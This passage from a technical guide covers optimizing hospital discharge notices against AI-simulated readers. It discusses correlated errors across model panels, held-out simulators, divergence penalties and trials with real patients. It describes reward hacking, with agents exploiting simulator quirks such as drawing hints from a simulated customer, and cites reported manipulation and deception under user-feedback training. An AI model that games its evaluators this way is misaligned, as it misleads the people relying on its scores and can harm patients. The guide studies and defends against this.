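| Tablets listed by time of day | 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 74% |
| Tablets listed by name | 50% | 80% | 62% | 64% | 65% |

A rule that rejected drafts on which the simulators disagreed would discard both drafts in the second table and keep both in the first. More generally, if five simulators' errors keep the same variance but ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the expected disagreement falls to a tenth, while the variance of the average's error rises from 20% of a single simulator's to 92%.

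Disagreement can also come from differences in scale. If one simulator scores every notice 15 points higher than the others, the panel looks divided even if all its members rank the drafts the same way. Before comparing the scores, the hospital should put them on a common scale based on patients' ratings of notices that it will not use to test the panel.

### Using disagreement to decide what to check

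In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared the results with real survey answers. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Averaging their answers therefore removed only 42% of it, about as much as averaging 1.7 models with independent errors would. Disagreement among the models can still help a team decide which predictions to check with people.

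Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly off by more than ten percentage points. When one estimate of the difference between two countries was invalid and another was valid, the models disagreed more about the invalid one 87% of the time. For estimates about a single country, they did so 71% of the time. Chance would give 50% in both cases. Much of the error the models shared was the same in every country, so it canceled when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's estimate from another's. A pass mark applies to a single predicted level rather than a difference, so the 71% is the closer guide to how well disagreement would flag a notice that passed wrongly.

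Sending the fifth of country comparisons with the most disagreement to people would have left a set in which 54.8% were invalid, compared with 63.7% of all the comparisons. Both figures exclude comparisons too uncertain to classify. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable way to decide what people should check first, but the remaining estimates still need checking.

Requiring every simulator to pass a notice has a similar limit. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to judge factual claims, some of which contained a wrong number. A majority accepted 42.7% of the false claims, and all three accepted 20.1%. Requiring unanimity also reduced the share of true claims accepted from 58.1% to 27.3%. Sending only split votes to a more careful check did not catch the 20.1%, because all three models had agreed on those claims.

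The same models accepted none of the false claims when Zhou and Lin gave them a trusted passage to compare each claim with. A hospital could use this method to check the dosages in a notice, but not to predict how patients will understand it.

The hospital can adapt Zhou and Lin's test for shared misses by giving the panel notices that patients have already found confusing. If each of three simulators passes 20% of these notices and their misses are independent, all three should pass the same notice in 0.8% of cases. If they actually do so in 8% of cases, unanimous passes are ten times as common as independence predicts. Differences in how hard the notices are to judge can contribute to the excess, but whatever the cause, the hospital would overrate a unanimous pass if it assumed the misses were independent.

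### How panels of real models performed

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of reward models on responses from two small generators, measuring errors against a separate reward model. A panel of four reward models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5 independent models. When the panel chose the highest-scoring of 32 responses, it overstated quality less than a single reward model did, by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%. Some of the improvement may have come from which models were on the panel, not just from using several, since the comparison always used the same single model.

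Afrin and Shihab also ran an audit on grade-school mathematics problems, using every possible panel from a set of five reward models. Selecting answers with all five models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one model did on average. With the plain average of all five scores, the selected answer was correct for 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among their 32 candidates. They tried five alternatives to the plain average, including taking the lowest score and weighting models by how their errors varied together, but none reliably led to better answers.

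The audit used small models to judge a task with known answers, not to simulate readers. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the audit could easily have missed modest differences between the rules. Still, a hospital has no reason from this audit to expect much from clever weighting.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to reading. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The nine models had an effective size of about 2.2. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a team would need the human answers to identify that model.

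All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions in the first set, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli estimated that about 0.02% would have been wrong if the models' errors had been independent. The models tended to find contradictions where most people did not. A panel with this tendency could misjudge how patients read two instructions that seem to conflict.

Some questions were ambiguous, which can make errors coincide. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective size was only 2.67. Kohli also asked the models for their own answers rather than predictions of people's answers. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors.

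More accurate models don't necessarily make a more independent panel. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared panels on 400 pairs of responses in which the better response was known. The models included frontier models (three Gemini models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) and much smaller open models.

| Panel | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Effective size | Majority-vote accuracy |
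|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All frontier models | 6 | 89% | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Frontier and small models together | 11 | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel had the largest effective size, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone were more accurate. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. Effective size measures how much averaging helps relative to the members' own errors, so a panel of poor simulators can have a large effective size and still predict badly.

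Hossain and colleagues also show how correlated votes can mislead a statistical test. If ten simulators compare two generators' notices for 100 patients, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, the difference was significant when every vote was treated as independent but not when each pair of responses was treated as one observation.

### Models that differ from pretraining on

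Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied panels of reward models well before these measurements, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human preferences, producing 25 reward models for each task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary text.

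The reward models' scores began to differ once one of the models was used to choose the best of several outputs. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the one choosing also tended to overrate its choices, while those from other pretrained models scored them significantly lower. Even after fine-tuning, models with a common origin shared many of the errors that this selection found.

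Panels of separately pretrained reward models chose better text. In a summarization task, a larger reward model scored their choices above the original generator's output 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for panels that shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The gain is modest, and it was measured with a model's scores rather than human judgments.

Even the more varied panels did not prevent exploitation. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against one, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries from a model trained against another panel doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the text so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Closer agreement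 within the panel during training is therefore not reassuring.

### Choosing the members

A hospital should first count the different models it has. Thirty simulated patients played by one model are useful for representing different patients, but they count as one member of the panel. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) supports this with 14,000 simulated survey respondents, each based on one real person. It reports that generating their answers again added only 12% of the variation that real people showed beyond what their recorded attributes predicted. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that accuracy improved quickly with the first few personas and then leveled off.

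The hospital should leave out simulators from the generator's own family where it can. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favored their own family's answers. But choosing one model from each family does not make the models independent. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective size fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because those models tended to fail on the same questions.

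A better approach is to test candidate members on drafts that patients have already rated, including drafts that a search chose. The hospital can then calculate each simulator's error on each draft and check whether adding a member makes the panel's average more accurate. A new member can make the average worse even if its errors have a low correlation with those of the other members. Suppose the first simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and the second's have one of 10. Even if their errors are independent, the error of a plain average has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, which is worse than the first simulator alone.

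When combining simulated readers, using different training data may matter more than using different brands of model. A classifier trained on patients' own quiz answers, if accurate enough, would probably add more to a prompted language model than a second prompted model would. Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues tested such a combination, so the hospital would have to measure the benefit itself.

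The plain average is a sensible default for combining the scores. Weighting simulators by their agreement with the rest is riskier. Apartsin and Aperstein found that this removed judges that scored at random. But when they added five judges with one common error to four competent ones, the five became the consensus, received all the weight and reversed the ranking.

### When the reference model is wrong

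To measure a panel's errors, a hospital needs to know how real patients respond. Collecting their responses is expensive, so the hospital might use one stronger model as the reference. That model's errors can make the panel look worse or better than it is.

Suppose 70% of patients would rate a notice "Very clear", and three simulators predict 69%, 70% and 71%. If the reference model predicts 55%, the simulators appear to share an error of about 15 points, even though they are nearly right. Now suppose only 60% of patients would give that rating, the simulators predict 78%, 80% and 82%, and the reference model predicts 79%. The simulators appear accurate because the reference model overestimates the share by about as much as they do.

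Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the reference look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. If five simulators have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference has independent errors with a variance of 0.5, the simulators' apparent errors have a correlation of 0.33, and the panel's effective size appears to be about 2.1 instead of 5. Errors in the reference don't change how much the simulators disagree, so that disagreement can't be used to detect the problem. Afrin and Shihab's own estimate of about 1.5 is subject to the same problem because they measured it against a reward model. The true effective size could be higher, or lower if that reward model shared the panel's errors.

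Eisenstein and colleagues' main reference was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as their panels. When they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preferences, as a second reference, they found more cases in which further training made the text worse. A larger model trained on the panel's data can therefore miss the exploitation it is meant to detect.

It is also hard to tell which reference to trust. Afrin and Shihab kept two reward models from different families out of the panels and compared their scores. The rank correlation was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which are closer to what a simulated reader has to judge. On those prompts, the two models tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

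Patients' ratings avoid the models' shared errors, but the average from a small group of patients is still noisy. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two references with independent errors. A hospital could randomly split the patients who rate each notice into two groups and subtract each group's average from the panel's score. The covariance between these two differences across notices estimates the variance of the panel's error, because the groups' random errors cancel on average. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single noisy reference gave estimates as high as 1.626, while two references gave estimates between 0.621 and 0.623.

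Human answers can also correct part of a shared error. Zerhoudi measured the six models' average error on each survey answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for five other countries. The typical error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, while the models' disagreement did not change. A hospital could use ratings from some groups of patients to correct its predictions for other groups reading the same notice. It would have to measure the error again after each new search.

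## Detecting and reducing exploitation before release

A hospital can't ask patients to rate new notices after every round of search or training. Between patient tests, it can score notices with a held-out simulator, which isn't used to choose texts or train the generator. If scores are rising because the generator exploits errors in the original simulator, they should rise less on a held-out simulator that doesn't make those errors.

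### Comparing two scores as search pressure rises

The training simulator is the one whose score the hospital uses to choose notices or train the generator. A basic test compares it with a held-out simulator in five steps:

1. Choose the held-out simulator before the search begins, preferably one with different training data as well as a different developer. Check both simulators on notices that patients have already rated.
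2. Set aside a group of patient cases that the generator never trains on.
3. At regular intervals, such as every 100 training steps, have the generator write notices for those cases and score them with both simulators. For best-of-n, do this at several values of n.
4. Plot both scores against search pressure. Stop when the held-out score levels off or falls while the training simulator's score keeps rising, and go back to the version with the highest held-out score.
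5. Score that version again on new cases, then test it on patients.

Staff shouldn't use the held-out scores to improve the generator's prompt or its reward. If they revise the prompt until the held-out score goes up, they are using the held-out simulator as a second training simulator.

A gap between the curves is not enough reason to stop optimizing. With best-of-n, the curves separate from the start because the winning draft's score is usually too high. In the earlier normal-distribution example, going from 16 drafts to 1,000 nearly doubles the gap between the training simulator's score and the score from a held-out simulator with independent errors, but the notices still improve.

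The curves move in different directions when the search starts to find large errors. In the example where one draft in 1,000 had a quirk that the simulator greatly overrated, the real response was lower with 1,000 drafts than with 100. A held-out simulator that didn't overrate the quirk would show the same fall.

The last step is necessary because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck. If ten versions of the generator are equally good and each held-out score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average.

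### Simulator hacking in LOGIGEN

In *LOGIGEN*, a team from Baidu and Tsinghua University trained agents to handle customer requests, with a language model playing the customer. A program set the reward by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent couldn't earn it just by pleasing the customer. But the customer's replies still affected how easy the task was, so an agent could learn phrasing that drew extra hints from that model and might not work on other models or real customers.

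To test for this, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They set DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature to 0.1 in one condition and 1.0 in the other.

Temperature controls how much a model's replies vary. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and at a temperature of 1.0 the program draws tokens with those probabilities. At any other temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.1 increases the 60% to 99.9%. The simulated customer then gives nearly the same reply every time it is in the same situation.

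The agent trained at 0.1 gained reward faster and reached a higher level than the agent trained at 1.0, so it looked like the better agent. But when the researchers had GPT-4.1, a held-out simulator, play the customer, this agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high throughout with DeepSeek-V3.2, the training simulator, so a test with that simulator would have missed the decline. The score of the agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent's.

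More varied replies probably helped by making tricks less reliable. Suppose an oddly worded question gets the simulated customer to reveal everything about the order in 60% of replies at a temperature of 1.0 and in nearly all replies at 0.1. Training at 0.1 strongly reinforces the odd question, but at 1.0 the question fails 40% of the time, so asking for the missing details is more likely to succeed.

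Changing the temperature can't correct an error that appears in every reply. A simulated patient that always takes "hold your metformin" to mean "stop taking it" will do so at any temperature, even if its wording varies. *LOGIGEN* suggests going further by using several different models as customers, giving them varied personas, and having them interrupt or make mistakes, but it doesn't test these ideas.

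The experiment compared only two temperatures, used one held-out model and involved no people. *LOGIGEN*'s main result, a success rate of 79.5%, has a related weakness because DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in both training and testing.

### Training with a more realistic simulator

Another approach is to make the training simulator behave more like people. In *MIMESIS* (October 2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on people's conversations with AI assistants, some of which included people's reports of why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The researchers then rewarded the model for showing 13 behaviors they had found in such conversations, including hiding a criterion, gradually changing the requirements and refusing to clarify.

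Two agents were trained by the same method, one with MIMESIS as the user and the other with GPT-5.5. Both were then tested in eight environments with nine other models playing the user. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.46 to 4.55 points, and averaged 29.54 against 26.10. It led by 31.10 to 26.85 even with GPT-5.6, the model most closely related to GPT-5.5 among the nine.

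The average rose to 31.09 when the researchers added coaching. After each conversation, another model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and wrote a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gave more weight to the words the agent would have been more likely to use if it had seen the note.

Phan and colleagues argue that ordinary models are poor stand-ins for users in training because they are too cooperative. On tau-bench, their agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82% to 84% of users played by three frontier models. With models trained to simulate users, its success rate was within about 10 points of its rate with real users. However, Zhou and colleagues also measured 63.6% with real users, using an older agent, GPT-5.2, while Phan and colleagues describe their agent as GPT-5.5. If Phan and colleagues reused the older figure, part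 of the gap between real and simulated users could come from GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

All nine test users were models, so their agreement could reflect shared errors. The result shows that the improvement carries over to other simulators, unlike that of *LOGIGEN*'s low-temperature agent, but it doesn't show that people would notice the improvement. Phan and colleagues mention that Suh and colleagues tested such agents on 283 people.

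Making simulated users more difficult does not always help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reduced how much of a simulated user's reply reached the agent, which removed information the agent needed to earn its reward. Agents trained only with these weaker users, with a mix of users, or with difficulty that changed over time served weak users no better than agents trained with users whose full replies got through. A difficult simulated patient is therefore useful only if the generator can still learn from the responses.

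The reward may also fail to show that a simulator is too easy. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), some simulated users revealed more information than they should have. On tasks the agent completed successfully, it made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions with these users, but earned the same reward. Training on such conversations would reinforce gathering less information. A team should therefore record how the agent reached its result as well as the score.

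### Errors that the held-out simulator shares

A held-out simulator reveals only the errors it doesn't share with the training simulator. In the normal case, suppose the two simulators' errors have the same spread and a correlation of ρ. If the training simulator overrates the chosen draft by 10 points, the held-out simulator overrates it by 10ρ points on average. The gap between their scores is therefore

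gap = (1 − ρ) × overstatement.

In the example with 16 drafts, the training simulator predicts 72.5%, but about 66% of patients respond as predicted. If ρ is 0.6, the held-out simulator predicts 70%, so the hospital sees a gap of 2.5 points between the simulators when the training simulator actually overstates the response rate by more than 6 points.

A hospital with drafts that patients have rated can estimate ρ, then divide the gap by 1 − ρ to estimate the overstatement. The result is sensitive to ρ. A gap of 2.5 points implies an overstatement of 5 points if ρ is 0.5 and 12.5 points if it is 0.8. An estimate of ρ from ordinary drafts may also be too low for drafts found by a search, as Eisenstein and colleagues' results with panels suggest.

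A falling held-out score is therefore a good reason to stop and ask patients, but a rising score is much weaker evidence that patients are responding better. Adding more held-out simulators helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

### Penalizing distance from the starting model

The hospital can also limit how far the generator moves from its starting point, usually with a KL penalty. The penalty takes little compute, but it also restricts changes that would help readers. Kwa and colleagues showed that it gives little protection against rare texts with hugely inflated scores.

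*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which responds much more strongly to rare texts. The divergence is computed by dividing each text's new probability by its old one, subtracting 1, squaring the result, averaging over texts from the starting model, and halving that average.

Suppose the generator used to write one overrated notice once in a million times and now writes it once in a hundred, while its other texts keep the same relative proportions. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence is about 50. A penalty on the chi-squared divergence would strongly discourage this change.

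Huang and colleagues apply this penalty when choosing among drafts, without retraining the generator. Their method gives each draft a weight of

(score − cutoff) / β,

or zero if the score is below the cutoff. The cutoff is set so that the average weight is 1, and a draft's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. A larger β makes the choice more cautious.

Suppose a generator writes four kinds of draft equally often, and the simulator scores them 60, 65, 70 and 90. Best-of-n with many drafts almost always chooses the 90-point kind, which may be the one the simulator overrates most. With β at 20, the cutoff is 51.25 and the four kinds are chosen about 11%, 17%, 23% and 48% of the time. With β at 10, the percentages are 0%, 8%, 21% and 71%. Generating more drafts brings the selection closer to these percentages but does not push it further toward the top score. Expected quality can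 still decline after an early peak, but Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on it.

The researchers tested the cautious method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, not on people. With the smallest of four reward models, choosing the best of 8,192 answers (best-of-n) lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6% compared with a single answer. The cautious method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better than the cautious method, at 13.1% against 12.4%, but this difference was also within the margin of error. The comparison somewhat favors the cautious method because the researchers used its best value of β but did not adjust the number of answers for best-of-n.

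Caution therefore seems most useful when the simulator is weak. But the hospital has to choose β, and the best value depends on how large the simulator's errors are and how often the generator writes good drafts.

### Hedging the choice among drafts

Khalaf and colleagues hedge in a similar way with soft best-of-n, which chooses among n drafts with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). Every draft is equally likely when λ is zero, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of drafts for each text and keeps the one with the highest score. With a suitable average number of drafts, it closely approximates training with a KL penalty, so a team can try different penalty strengths without retraining the generator.

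HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing how much search pressure to apply, needs a sample of texts with both simulator scores and true ratings. It ranks the texts by simulator score and calculates how their average true rating would change with more pressure. It then picks the setting at which the average true rating stops improving.

A hospital could do this for best-of-n with one set of rated drafts. Suppose that, when drafts are ranked by simulator score, the share of patients who rate a draft "Very clear" rises steadily from 50% at the bottom to 70% just below the top 5%, then drops to 50% in the top 5%, which the simulator badly overrates. The chance that the highest-scoring of n drafts comes from that top 5% is 1 − 0.95^n.

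| Drafts | Chance that the winner is in the top 5% | Real response to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 19% | 63.0% |
| 16 | 56% | 58.3% |
| 64 | 96% | 50.7% |

The hospital should use about four drafts. With 16, it would do worse than with no search, even though the simulator ranks the other 95% of drafts correctly.

In a similar experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between the proxy score and the true reward for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more drafts, soft best-of-n with the right λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also tested reward models trained in the usual way, but used another reward model, rather than people, to measure the true reward.

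The main cost is collecting true ratings. The hospital needs many ratings near the top of the ranking, where the damage occurs, but a random sample of 200 drafts would include only about ten from the top 5%. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge or a stronger reward model could supply the ratings. That would be cheaper, but the hospital would then be tuning its search to that model's errors.

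### Retraining the simulator as the generator changes

Unlike these methods, retraining can correct the simulator itself. The hospital can collect patients' responses to notices from the latest version of the generator, add them to the simulator's training data and retrain it before continuing. This gives the simulator examples of the text it is most likely to misjudge. The hospital has to recruit patients for every round and rescore old notices, because scores from before and after retraining aren't comparable.

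In *DIAL* (2025), Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues retrained a scorer in this way, but the model it scored was a simulated user. At Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot, they fine-tuned a Llama model to imitate the chatbot's users. They trained a discriminator to tell simulated conversations from real ones, and trained the simulated user to produce replies that the discriminator classified as real. They explain that a simulator optimized continuously against a fixed discriminator would eventually exploit its errors. They therefore trained a new discriminator in each of three rounds, using conversations from the latest simulator.

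To see whether the simulator had become more useful, they compared the error rates of 14 versions of the chatbot with simulated users to their error rates with real users. The correlation between the two rose from 0.53 before the first round to 0.82 after the second, then fell to 0.78 after the third. With only 14 chatbots, that last change could easily be due to chance. The simulator also correctly predicted the direction of the differences in a live test of three chatbots.

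Like Phan and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues checked their simulator against real users' behavior. But they used GPT-5 to identify the mistakes in both the real and the simulated conversations, so the comparison would miss any kind of mistake that GPT-5 overlooks. They had not yet trained a chatbot with the simulator, so they couldn't say whether people would prefer a chatbot trained with it.

In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against an improved simulator, but they fitted it once and then left it unchanged. In one task, an assistant helped a simulated user edit a document and was scored on how much the final wording overlapped with a target text. Without training against a simulator, the assistant scored 32.2. Training with an ordinary prompted simulator lowered the score to 26.1 and increased the average output length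 by about 60%. Wang and colleagues report that such simulators tend to accept bad work or give away the answer. Training with the fitted simulator raised the score to 34.6 and slightly shortened the output.

On mathematics problems, training with the prompted simulator raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%, and training with the fitted one raised it to 91.5%. A simulator that is harmful for one task can therefore be useful for another.

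No people took part in these tests. The fitted simulator was trained on conversations in which a larger Qwen model played the user, although Wang and colleagues describe the simulator as aligned with human behavior.

They also prove a limit on how far an assistant's results with real users can differ from its results in simulation. The limit grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length because an unrealistic early reply can affect every later turn. If the simulator's error is the same at every turn, the limit for ten turns is about 3.7 times the limit for five. A hospital that uses a simulated patient to comment on successive redrafts should therefore keep the number of rounds small.

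An older method uses a second model to block bad examples during training, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reported that this helped only partly and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### Warning signs and responses

Any of these signs can have an innocent cause, so the response usually includes a check with patients.

| Warning sign | Response |
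|---|---|
| The training simulator's score keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls. | Stop, return to the version with the highest held-out score and score it again on new cases. |
| Both scores rise quickly to near the maximum. | Ask patients to rate a sample before continuing, because the simulators may share an error. |
| The score drops when the simulator's temperature, persona or wording changes. | Train with more varied replies or with several different simulators. |
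| Notices get longer, or the same phrase or layout appears in most of them. | Remove that feature from some notices, keep the content the same and compare patients' answers. |
| An agent earns the same reward with fewer questions or checks. | Look for information that the simulated user gives away, and correct the simulator before training further. |
| The winning drafts have scores far above the rest. | Have patients rate the highest-scoring drafts, then use fewer drafts or a hedged choice. |
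| More notices pass, but only after many retries. | Limit the number of attempts and improve the generator. |
| Scores rise mainly for one group of simulated patients. | Read that group's notices and test them on real patients from the group. |
| The simulator predicted patients' ratings of older notices well but overrates the newest ones. | Retrain it with ratings of the newest notices and measure its error again. |

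## Testing the optimized text on real readers

A hospital can use a held-out simulator to detect that its search has gone wrong, but it needs to test the notices on patients to confirm that they have improved. In the decisive test, the hospital randomly assigns patients to receive either an optimized or an unoptimized notice, then compares the gain it observes with the gain its simulator predicted.

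Five studies have tested optimized text on real readers or done something close to it. People usually responded better to the optimized text, but training against the most common kind of simulated user didn't detectably improve their responses. Some of the successful projects also had side effects that a higher score would not show.

### Comparing the predicted gain with the real one

Suppose the simulator in the earlier best-of-16 example also adds 15 points to its prediction for every notice. It now predicts that 75% of patients will rate a first draft "Very clear" and that 87.5% will give that rating to the best of 16 drafts. The real figures are still 60% and about 66%, so the real gain is about 6 points, about half the predicted gain of 12.5. The added 15 points are in both predictions and cancel out, so the difference between the predicted and real gains comes only from the error that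 the search added.

The unoptimized notices should be first drafts by the same generator for the same patients. If the hospital used its old template instead, and 54% of patients found it very clear, the gain would be 12 points. Staff would conclude that the simulator was accurate, when half of the gain came from switching to an AI writer rather than from the search.

The hospital should finalize both sets of notices and record the predicted gain before it recruits anyone. It should randomly assign notices to individual patients, not to wards or weeks, because patients on a surgical ward differ from those on a heart ward. It should exclude patients whose ratings helped build the simulator. If the hospital tests several optimized versions and picks the best, it needs to measure that version again with new patients, because the highest of several results probably overstates the true gain.

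The test should collect from each patient both the type of response the simulator predicts and some evidence of the intended outcome. For a discharge notice, that could mean asking patients to rate its clarity on the day they receive it, then phoning them a week later to ask which tablets they are taking.

A cheaper design is to show each reader both notices side by side and ask which is better. The win rate is usually the number of wins plus half the ties, divided by the total number of comparisons. Differences between readers matter less because each person judges both texts. The design works for measuring preferences but not for quizzes, because patients at home have only one notice and readers who see both are taught the content twice.

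With enough patients, the hospital can add a third group that receives the best of 4 drafts. If those notices do as well as the best of 16, the extra search isn't worth its risk.

### How many readers the test needs

If two notices are equally good, the optimized one should win half of the side-by-side comparisons. To detect a true preference of p, the hospital needs about

n = [0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

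independent comparisons. The 0.98 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. For a preference of 55%, the formula gives about 780.

| True preference for the optimized text | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 58% | 300 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 50 |

Answers from the same reader are not independent, because someone who likes short notices will tend to choose the shorter one every time. If each reader gives m answers, and any two of them have a correlation of c, the hospital has to multiply the number of answers it would need if they were independent by 1 + (m − 1)c. With a correlation of 0.2, it needs about 1,400 answers from 280 readers if each gives five, or about 3,700 answers from nearly 190 readers if each gives twenty. Even with unlimited answers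 from each reader, it would need about 160 readers.

Patients who read the same notice also tend to give similar answers. Testing three notices on 1,000 patients gives precise results for those three but little information about the rest of the generator's output, so the hospital should spread its readers over many notices.

When each patient sees only one notice, the test needs more patients. Detecting a rise from 60% to 66% with 80% power takes about 1,000 patients in each group. A hospital that trusted its simulator's prediction of a 12.5-point gain would recruit only about 220 per group. If the real gain were 6 points, that test would have only about a 26% chance of detecting an improvement, so the hospital should plan for a gain well below the predicted one.

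### Assistants trained with role-played and realistic users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) is the best controlled of the five studies because only the simulated user differed between conditions. The team trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to help users over conversations of up to five turns. A larger Qwen model wrote the user's messages. Two LLM judges, each given a description of what the user wanted, then scored the conversation, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring behavior more probable. Each training run used around 100,000 simulated conversations, so the search pressure was high.

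The researchers built four simulated users from the same 14-billion-parameter model. They prompted the simplest to act as a person with a given goal. The second began with a real person's first message and role-played the rest. The third also had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. They fine-tuned the fourth on what people wrote in about 270,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

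They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two anonymous assistants. In each of at least five turns, the participant chose the better of two replies, and the conversation continued from that one. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

Training against the simplest role-played user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Yet people preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. A small improvement is possible, but the study found no sign of one. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% of those with the role-play-trained one (53.4% to 61.1%).

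A judge's score and a win rate are on different scales, so we can't use these figures to calculate how many points the judge's score overstates the gain by. But they show that two assistants can both gain a lot in score and still differ greatly in what people get from them.

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulated user, and with a held-out simulated user fine-tuned on different conversations, most of them with newer OpenAI models. Each row of the table is a simulated user at test time, and each column is an assistant. Some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

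| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with role-play and real first message | Trained with role-play, real first message and personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, real first message and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
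| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out, fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

In the first row, the assistant trained with the simplest role-play scores 88.5 and the one trained with the fine-tuned user scores 88.7. A team that had only the role-played user would have considered them equally good, although people preferred the second. With the held-out simulated user, the second scores almost 10 points higher, which matches people's preference.

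The test with a held-out simulated user did not reveal that the role-play-trained assistant had failed to improve with people. That assistant scored 73.0 with the held-out user, 11.9 points above the untrained assistant. If the team had waited for the held-out score to fall before testing with people, it would never have done so. One possible reason is that the same two judges scored every cell of the table, so changing the user did not remove the judges' errors. The simulated conversations also covered many kinds of request, while the people only did writing tasks.

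The ranking can depend on when training stops. In an exploratory experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* compared two agents, one trained with a smaller model playing the customer and the other with a larger one. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outscored the other when tested with the customer model it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, that advantage had disappeared. The researchers trained each agent only once, so chance may explain part of the change. Even so, teams should run such comparisons at more than one point in training.

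### Light selection of news articles and sales pitches

Two other studies optimized much less strongly against their simulators. Soós and colleagues used theirs, which answers quiz questions as a student might, to filter training data. They had a model write several news articles about each scientific abstract, kept the articles with a positive simulated learning gain, and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The simulator never scored the Qwen model's own text during training, so that model had little opportunity to learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

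Readers who were shown two articles about the same abstract preferred the one from the fine-tuned generator in 87.0% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval was 79.0% to 92.2%, which corresponds to about 100 comparisons. The other article came from the strongest of three baselines, an agentic news generator built on the same Qwen model.

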